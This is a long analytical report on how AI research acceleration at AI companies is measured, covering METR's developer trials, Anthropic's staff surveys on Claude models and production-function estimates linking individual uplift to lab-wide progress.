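The developer's real speed-up has risen from 1.6× to almost 2.6×, but the trial has measured 10% both times. Adding participants would only make the wrong figure more precise. The example is more extreme than METR's data, in which withholding seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks. Still, it shows why a flat series of trial results would have been poor evidence that the speed-up wasn't changing.

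Other faults added to the bias. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Recorded times were also unreliable, because developers using agents often worked on something else while they waited. If a developer starts three agents on three tasks at nine o'clock and all three are done by noon, recording three hours for each task adds up to nine hours of work in a three-hour morning. If each task would have taken three hours by hand, the records show no gain, even though the developer got three times as much done.

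In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) searched METR's released data for signs of the missing gains. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of those in the data, which raised the overall figure to about 20%.

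The difference between 12% and 5% is what one would expect if developers can partly tell where AI helps, which makes the selection problem more believable. It is not strong evidence, because TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that gave a large difference. The adjusted figure of 20% is more seriously limited because it extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, whereas the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90%. If that saving is typical of the tasks developers held back, 20% is much too low, but the data cannot show whether it is typical.

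### Why the comparison group disappears

The difficulty METR had in its second trial applies to other trials too, because the more AI helps, the more output a person gives up by working without it. Someone whom AI makes 10% faster may agree to work without it for a month to help the research. A researcher whom it makes twice as productive would lose half of that month's output, and one whom it makes ten times as productive would lose nine-tenths. An AI company racing its competitors would be asking its own staff to accept that loss in order to measure it. Trials are therefore easiest to run while the effect is small, and they become hard to run at about the point where a safety policy depends on their results.

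Higher pay can keep developers in a comparison group for longer, but their skills may change over that time. Rush suggested in his reply to Willison that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at programming without it. A trial would then find a larger speed-up even if the AI itself were no better. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in randomised trials with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes of AI help with problems such as arithmetic, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. These were short exercises, and professionals' skills may be more durable. But any such bias would be in the opposite direction to the bias from withheld tasks, so it is hard to say whether a given trial result is too high or too low.

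Some of the work people do with AI has no baseline to compare it with, because they would not have done it by hand. Developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and value uplift, which is the increase in the value of what people produce. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to build a tool in a day that would have taken a month by hand. The speed-up on that task is very large. But the tool was worth only about three days of work, so nobody would have spent a month on it, and the value uplift is only about threefold. A trial that made half of the researchers build the tool by hand would measure the speed-up correctly, but the result would be a poor measure of research progress.

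### Other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six ways to continue. One is to keep testing single tasks, another is to use questionnaires, and the other four are meant to keep some form of comparison.

The smallest change would be to run shorter experiments and pay participants more. People who would refuse to work without AI for two months may accept two days. Randomising developers rather than tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing, would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. However, METR expects that even more people would then refuse to take part, and that the results would be less precise because differences between developers would no longer cancel out.

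*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used observational data, which require no volunteers, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that all would otherwise have developed similarly. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of completed work items and projects hardly rose, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewers had become the bottleneck. They took longer over each change, commented more and sent a larger share back.

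These were not AI research companies, and a firm counted as an adopter even if only some of its engineers used the tools. The result is still a reason for caution about figures such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. The method also needs a comparison group, which will disappear as the last firms adopt agents.

The many smaller studies would also be hard to combine into a trend over time, because their measures overlap so little. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. They concluded that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer that holds across settings.

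The last of METR's options is to give everyone the same fixed task. Participants then can't hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand, but the work is less realistic, which was METR's criticism of the earlier studies. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes dropping the group without AI as well. Evaluators would estimate how long each of 50 tasks takes a person without AI, then time engineers doing them with the newest model. If the tasks took an hour each on average, a round would cost roughly $10,000, which is cheap enough to repeat with every release. But if evaluators estimate 80 hours for a task that takes 40, they double the measured speed-up, and the mistake could go unnoticed because nobody does the task without AI.

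METR tried another solution in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had to make a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time, which excludes time when only the AI is working and so avoids the confusion over parallel agents. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×.

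Few people would refuse to work with the previous model for a day, so this comparison could remain possible long after a trial can no longer include a group without AI. A company could repeat it at each release and multiply the results. If people worked 1.5 times as fast with the next model as with Fable 5, the combined gain over the two releases would be 2.7× (1.8 × 1.5). That would show how quickly the help from AI is growing, which is useful for a warning, but not how large it is compared with having no AI, because no step compares the earliest model with working without AI. Errors in each step would also multiply. And because a computer can check a script's running time, a 1.8× gain on that kind of task could accompany a much smaller gain over a researcher's whole week.

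## Staff surveys inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Surveys don't require staff to stop using AI, so a company can run them even when staff would refuse to join a trial. It can also ask staff about a model before releasing it. Anthropic relied more on surveys as its models saturated its automated tests. In November 2025, it used one to support its judgement that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research. Three months later, its judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

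The threshold at that time differed from the one in Anthropic's current policy. A model would cross the earlier threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The surveys therefore covered whether the model could replace a junior colleague, as well as how much more productive it made staff.

### The survey of August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 to learn how AI was changing their work. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive with it. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

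Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind these figures, asked how Claude affected people's productivity and offered eight answers, from getting less done than before to getting more than twice as much done in the same time. About one in seven people chose the top answer. An engineer who got 2.1 times as much done would have chosen the same answer as one who got ten times as much done. The average therefore depends on the number Anthropic assigned to that answer, and a second round with the same form would have missed any further gains among people who had already chosen it.

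Some of the extra work people do with AI may have little value. Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including exploratory research that wasn't worth doing by hand and nice-to-have tools such as interactive dashboards. Anthropic's records roughly support the gain that staff reported. Engineers merged 67% more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but this count doesn't measure the value of the work.

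Anthropic's survey form began by asking for the respondent's name, and the company acknowledges that people may have overstated Claude's benefits because they weren't anonymous. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to take part. Just over half of the responses came from open posts on internal channels, and 31% of the 207 people Anthropic contacted directly replied.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the heavy users

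For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed a smaller group of 18 technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks and took notes on its strengths and weaknesses before estimating how much more productive it made them.

Anthropic decided that this survey would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below 3×. The median estimated gain was 100%, or 2×. Nobody believed the model had crossed the threshold, though two people described it, with caveats, as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher. A few people reported very large gains, which raised the mean to 220%, or 3.2×. If Anthropic had used the mean instead of the median, the same answers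 would not have ruled out the threshold.

Most participants would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, so much of the gain came from the tool around the model, which a company can improve at any time. A survey run only when a new model is ready could miss gains made between models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the five people who said yes

Heavy users know a model's limits best, but they may also have the work that is easiest to automate. Anthropic deliberately included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance in its survey on Claude Opus 4.6. The 16 respondents reported productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

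The median gain was the same for Opus 4.6 as for Opus 4.5, but the sample had also changed to a broader group. If ordinary users gain less than heavy users, equal medians would mean that the gain had grown, so the survey can't show whether it grew or stayed the same. The respondents' direct comparison of the models is more useful here. None of them considered the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 larger than the previous step, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

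The safety judgement depended on a different question, in which Anthropic asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of work on tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job.

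Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered yes. Several had given other answers that fit poorly with their yes, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it recorded the final result as 0 of 16. It had not set a cutoff for the survey in advance this time, though it expected that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers from most parts of the company.

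In the system card, Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, used the survey as evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The report also cited two suites of research tests that no longer helped to rule out danger, a set of hard coding problems of which the model solved just under half, and Anthropic's own tracking of the pace of improvement. That pace seemed steady, but Anthropic had low confidence in this. The argument therefore depended mostly on the survey.

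### METR's review

METR examined this argument in the spring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR had seen Anthropic's unpublished questionnaire, and several of its objections concern the wording.

The lowest answer on the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. Fifteen such answers would be consistent with any risk below 50%, but Anthropic used them to support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

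The form also made clear to respondents which answer would be convenient. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards linked to the threshold, and its first line described the survey as a main input into ruling out that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

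The follow-up may have biased the results in the same direction, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody corrected them. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to believe Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. Still, people may be less willing to defend an alarming answer to a colleague than to select it on a form.

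One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but counted the missing response as a no in its risk report. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

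METR treated the sample size as a minor weakness. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, the survey could plausibly have missed disagreement among about one in six of the technical staff. METR was more doubtful that the answers were accurate, because developers in its own trial had misjudged how AI affected their speed. It especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they hadn't used for long would improve with better tools.

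The largest gap in the argument was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing the researchers, and a better questionnaire would not have closed it. METR gave the example of AI that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results while people still choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied partly on information that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR also had its own test results, and by then the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

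Months of public use can confirm a company's decision afterwards, but they can't help it decide before release. This evidence is also unavailable when a company keeps a model largely to itself, as Anthropic did with its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's review did not cover.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 4× figure

Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, while METR was still working on the review. Anthropic had again asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One of 18 thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it questioned people further, as they had for Opus 4.6, but did not change them.

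The published count of yes answers rose from none of 16 to five of 18, mostly because Anthropic skipped the follow-up this time. Five people had also said yes about Opus 4.6 before the follow-up.

The productivity figure did rise. Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview helped them compared with having no AI at all, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4×. METR describes this survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. A geometric mean multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, so a few very high answers raise it less than they raise an ordinary mean. For example, answers of 2× and 8× have a geometric mean of 4× and an ordinary mean of 5×. A geometric mean can never exceed the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.5×. The difference in averaging therefore doesn't explain the rise, but the difference in who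 answered might explain part of it.

| Model and date | Respondents | Reported productivity | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in general, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5× on average | Not asked |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | Median 2×, mean 3.2× | None said yes |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Median 2×, mean 2.5× | 5 said yes at first, none after follow-up |
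| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 on replacement, about 130 on productivity | Geometric mean about 4× | 1 said yes, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months |

A typical answer of 4× would probably have failed the test that Anthropic set for Opus 4.5, which was a median below 3×. By April Anthropic no longer used that test, and it argued that individual productivity gains don't speed up progress by the same amount. It took the survey seriously but based its decision mainly on daily experience with the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview was below the new threshold.

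In the first weeks of internal use, several Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that people had overlooked. Still, these checks suggest that a survey taken in a model's first weeks may give too high a figure.

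By autumn 2026, an informal figure of about 12× was circulating. It can't be read as a tripling since April unless it came from asking a comparable group of respondents the same question.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the 4× figure in detail in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He starts from the fact that Anthropic never explained what the number meant. The company did not publish the question or say how long people had spent answering it, and it left unclear how much it believed the result itself.

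Greenblatt points out that "4× more productive" could mean a researcher uplift of 4×, or the equivalent of four times as many similar employees. It could also mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI did three-quarters of the work. A company could meet either of the last two conditions with a much smaller researcher uplift. As a reader commented on the Redwood Research post, these two are poor measures because they ignore how AI changes the work a company takes on.

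Anthropic had not defined its 4× figure, and how alarming the figure was depended on the definition. If it meant researcher uplift, Greenblatt would expect Anthropic to be close to its threshold of doubled progress, and he would shorten his median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding from four years away to about 1.3. He thought it very unlikely that researcher uplift was 4×. His own guess, held with low confidence, was about 1.55×, and he believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would also give a figure closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

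Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, still considers a careful survey of employees, managers and leaders one of the best ways to estimate researcher uplift, particularly for unreleased models. Outsiders can't test these models, and they had almost no other direct evidence about the effect of Mythos Preview. Ideally, he would have a third party run the survey in the same way at every AI company. He argues that if Anthropic thought its poll had little value, it should have said so or left the number out.

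Proposals differ on whom to survey. Greenblatt would choose people who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting AI, even if that makes the sample less representative. METR recommends managers, or staff who study productivity, because they may be less biased about other people's output than individuals are about their own. In a footnote on the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic notes that a few enthusiasts with unusual work can give a distorted picture, which is a reason to sample more widely. Greenblatt's choice seems best for a single estimate, because the question is hard and most people would misunderstand it. But people who think a lot about AI forecasting may share assumptions about how fast AI is improving, and averaging their answers would not remove a shared error.

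### METR's survey of speed and value

METR tried more careful wording in its own survey of 349 technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked one question about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and three about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their leadership.

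The median answer on speed was 3×. On value, the medians ranged from 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question.

The gap exists partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The other 90% of the week is unchanged, so the speed-up over the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9×. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary work, the academic has produced no more value than in a week without AI.

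Research code can show the same pattern. Kwa suggests that AI may speed people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is only 5–20% as valuable as normal code. At 20 times the speed, an hour of such work is worth as much as an hour of normal coding by hand if the code has 5% of the value, and four times as much if it has 20%. Kwa adds that, because coding with AI is fun, some staff may write code that does nothing for the research.

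Respondents also answered the questions about value inconsistently. One question asked how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should answer "one half" to the second question, but the answers to the two questions differed noticeably. METR had also expected higher numbers when it asked how many copies of a person without AI it would take to replace that person, since a team has to coordinate, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Respondents apparently distinguished speed from value but not faster work from more workers, a finer distinction on which Greenblatt's definitions depend.

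METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. Seven people claimed a gain of 10× or more on at least two of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew the result of its trial, though they may also have overcorrected or may do different work.

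About 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and they may have had unusually strong views on AI. Most did not work at a leading AI company. The results are therefore weak evidence of the level of uplift at Anthropic, but the gap between 3× and 1.4–2× is a good reason to doubt any figure from a survey that doesn't specify which of the two quantities it measures.

### Comparing one round with the next

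An inaccurate survey can still detect a change if its errors stay the same. Suppose staff always overstate their uplift by a factor of 1.5. If they report 2× in spring and 3× in autumn, the true figures are 1.33× and 2×. Reported and true uplift both rise by half, so the survey gives the right growth even though both reported levels are too high.

Repeated surveys can show how fast AI's help is growing only if the company asks the same kind of people the same question each time. Anthropic's rounds from August 2025 to April 2026 differed in sample, wording or averaging. AI's help was probably growing, since the typical answer rose from 1.5× to about 4×, but the rounds don't give a reliable rate. METR used identical wording for three dates, and the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3× for March 2025, 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× for March 2027. However, people gave all three answers in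 one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether those who predicted 2.5× for March 2027 report it then.

Identical survey rounds can still mislead if the error grows between them. In METR's example, suppose that better AI lets the academic spend the same four hours on a more elaborate website that would have taken 60 times as long by hand but is worth no more. The speed-up for the week rises from 3.9× to 6.9×, while the value of the week's work stays the same. As AI makes more low-value work quick to do, answers to a repeated question about speed could show acceleration that isn't there. A question about value avoids this error, though people find it harder to answer.

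The level is harder to establish, and a company needs it to know how close it is to a threshold. In April 2026, the staff's figure of 4× was more than two and a half times Greenblatt's estimate for the same company. Correcting such a figure requires knowing how much people overstate. The only study METR knows of that has compared survey answers with measured results for the same people and the same quantity is its own small trial from early 2025, when the models were much weaker.

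## Calculating lab-wide progress from individual speed-ups, April to November 2026

A survey can at best measure how much faster researchers work, but Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast its models improve. Connecting the two requires estimating how much extra progress faster researchers produce when the company's computing power grows no faster than before. Economists make such estimates with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. In AI research, the main inputs are researchers' work and computing power for experiments.

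### From researcher uplift to overall progress

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used a production function to work out what Anthropic's survey figure of 4× would mean if it referred to researcher uplift:

research speed = U^0.55 × C^0.45

U is the researcher uplift, C is the factor by which computing power for experiments increases, and research speed is how many times faster the company finds better algorithms. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the research speed. Doubling only the researchers' speed raises it by 46%, and doubling only the computing power raises it by 37%. This form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, assumes that each doubling of one input raises research speed by the same percentage, however scarce the other input has become.

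Faster research speeds up only the part of progress that comes from algorithms. Greenblatt puts that part at about two thirds and attributes the rest to larger training runs:

overall speed = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

If the uplift U is 4 and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. For overall progress to go twice as fast, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 5.3×. Greenblatt guessed at the time that Anthropic's uplift was 1.55×, which would speed up overall progress by less than a fifth.

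The exponents are rough guesses. Greenblatt also considers it somewhat plausible that labour's exponent is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3, and the calculated lab-wide progress differs greatly between those values.

| Exponent for labour | Exponent for computing power | Overall speed at 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1× | 3.7× |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.75× | 5.3× |
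| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3× | 21× |

If labour's exponent is 0.7, a company with an uplift of 4× has already doubled its rate of progress. If the exponent is 0.3, its staff would have to become five times faster than they already are to reach that point. The required uplift also depends on how progress is split between algorithms and training runs. Anthropic's policy illustrates its threshold with a year in which the two contribute equally. With that split, research has to go three times as fast to double overall progress, which requires an uplift of 7.4× under Greenblatt's main exponents.

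### Anthropic's much higher requirement

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was the 4× from the survey, doubling would take about 40×. Greenblatt was very sceptical because his formula gives a more than fivefold acceleration for a 40× uplift. He understood the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, to require about 8× for a doubling.

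An uplift of 40× would produce only a doubling if labour's exponent were about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value Greenblatt considers plausible. The disagreement shrinks if Anthropic privately believed its staff had overstated their gains. If the true uplift were 1.5×, ten times that would be 15×, which fits an exponent of about 0.34. Anthropic did not publish its method, so outsiders could not tell whether it disagreed with them about the effect of computing power or thought its own survey overstated the gains. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its model or let a third party review it privately.

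The choice of model affects how a company interprets its warning signs. Suppose staff credibly report an uplift of 8×. A company that expects to need 40× will conclude that it is far from the threshold, while one that uses the AI Futures Project's figure will conclude that it has reached it.

### Kwa's inference from merged code

The uplift in these calculations comes from surveys, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In July, Kwa tried to infer the uplift from what staff had produced instead, using data from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which charts the code each contributor merged per day. That amount was 2.5× the 2021–2024 average in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8× in the first quarter of 2026 and 8× in the second.

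Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but stresses that he is quite unsure of it. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. If staff produce eight times the code and the same amount of everything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the factor would be 3.2.

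This formula is Cobb-Douglas again, so it assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. An elasticity of 0 would mean that one can't replace the other at all, and higher values mean that replacement is easier. Kwa found that the elasticity hardly affects the result once the amount of code is known, even though extra code is of little use if research mostly needs better ideas.

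This is because researchers move their time to wherever it helps most. If code is a poor substitute for other work, with an elasticity of 0.5, they spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times the code, they would then need coding to be about 23 times as fast. They would spend only 17% of their time on it and gain a lot from the hours freed for other work. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, and a coding speed-up of 4.8× is enough to produce the same amount of code. The uplift is 2.75× in the first case and 2.9× in the second.

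An elasticity of 0 doesn't fit the data. It would mean that every unit of research needs a fixed amount of other work, so faster coding could at most double the amount of code, but Anthropic's staff had produced eight times as much.

The uplift barely depends on the elasticity because the code multiple happens to be close to 7.4, where the opposing effects cancel. At a code multiple of 30×, the same equations give an uplift of 3.5× for an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5× for an elasticity of 2. A company that keeps using this method as its code output grows will therefore also need to record how much time its researchers spend coding.

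To compare the 2.8× uplift with Anthropic's threshold, Kwa puts it into Greenblatt's formula for research speed and gets 1.77×. He estimates that reaching the threshold would require an uplift of about 3.5×, which doubles research speed. But the threshold concerns overall progress, and in Greenblatt's model a third of that comes from larger training runs. When those are included, an uplift of 2.8× gives about 1.5× overall progress, and even 3.5× gives only about 1.7×. The same calculation for earlier quarters shows how the estimate would have changed over time.

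| Period | Code merged per contributor | Implied researcher uplift | Implied overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.4× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.5× |

The figure for early 2026 is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling. This method is useful for early detection mainly because a company can count merged code every day.

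### Wordier code, low-value code and misallocated time

The calculation assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

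AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.8 gives about 4.4×. Kwa uses this figure in a version of the model where AI speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code a large experiment depends on. That version gives an uplift of 1.8× to 2.1×, compared with 2.3× to 2.7× without the correction for extra lines.

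Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5×, and the newer models didn't seem much wordier to the people using them. If so, the rise from 2.5× to 8× mostly reflects more code being written, not the same code written at greater length. He concedes that this could change if researchers no longer have time to read the models' code, because nobody would notice the bloat.

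Much of the new code may also be unnecessary for research. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, and it is unclear how much the fixes helped its research. Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' output would have taken by hand. It treats such estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers might not have done some of the work without AI.

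The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances the research, so it overstates the uplift if some of them write code for fun. Kwa expects this error to grow with uplift, whereas the error from wordiness is closer to a constant factor. As with repeated surveys, only the growing error would look like acceleration.

Kwa thinks that an uplift below 2× would require one or more of these effects to be very large. That seems too confident, because moderate effects compound. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of the rest adds nothing to the research, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7×. The uplift is then 1.6× and the overall speed 1.2×. Anthropic could narrow the range with its own data, for example by comparing how many lines its old and new code uses for the same function.

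### Cotra's reverse calculation

In November, Cotra ran the calculation in reverse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Cotra asked how much AI must be helping researchers to produce that change.

Cotra widens the figure of 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate of algorithmic progress to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain. The next step is to assume that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, which makes both exponents one half. Research speed is then the square root of the uplift, so a speed of 2 to 3 times normal implies an uplift of 4× to 9×. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3× lies within that range.

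Running the formula backwards, from overall acceleration to individual uplift, magnifies any error in the acceleration figure. METR's interval for the acceleration ran from roughly 1.3× to 3×, which in Greenblatt's version of the formula implies an uplift of about 2× to 12×. Even a good measurement of overall progress would therefore leave a company unsure how much faster its researchers had become.

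The range of 4× to 9× applies when progress first doubles. The requirement then rises because the company uses up easy ideas faster. Suppose that research effort has to triple each year for algorithms to keep improving 3× a year, and that hiring and new chips provide this. If algorithms improve at double the normal rate, the company gets through two years' worth of ideas in one year, so its effort has to grow ninefold. Hiring and new chips still provide only a tripling, so AI has to supply another tripling every year to prevent a slowdown. If labour's exponent is one half, the uplift would have to grow ninefold a year to supply that tripling.

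Cotra reaches the rough figure of 10× by allowing for several months of this effect, which is close to the 12× that Anthropic staff were informally reporting. The agreement supports the estimate only weakly, because staff had probably overstated their uplift in earlier rounds and a different exponent would have moved Cotra's figure well away from theirs.

By Kwa's method, a 10× uplift would require a hundredfold increase in code if AI helped only with coding, but the increase by mid-2026 was eightfold. The two estimates can both be right if AI had also made most of the other work much faster by October. If AI speeds up everything tenfold, code output rises only tenfold, a level Kwa thought Anthropic might have reached by the end of June. So anyone who accepts Cotra's figure should also expect large gains in planning experiments and interpreting results, and Anthropic can check for those gains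 separately.

### Whether the uplift feeds on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for progress to keep accelerating even if the company adds no staff or computing power. In the paper's rough calibration, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

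To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues spread the survey's 4× figure over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point, below the required 15%. They think 4× is very likely an overestimate, and they note that research effort rises less than staff speed because labour is only one input. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 4× uplift raises research speed 2.15×, or about 5% a point.

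This is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. The average could therefore be low even if recent models exceed 15%. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September, before METR's assessment, and used a survey from March. A company that repeated the calculation for each new model would see sooner whether the gain was approaching the condition.

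### Whether computing power for experiments is a hard limit

All these estimates of overall progress assume that faster researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Many people in the field doubt they can do so for long. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power, so even abundant AI labour would not speed up progress enormously.

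GovAI lists several ways to do more research with the same chips: predicting results from smaller experiments, running each experiment with less computing power, choosing research approaches that need less of it, and finding improvements that require no experiments. A fast researcher can also spend longer deciding which experiments are worth running. Economists dispute how far such measures can go.

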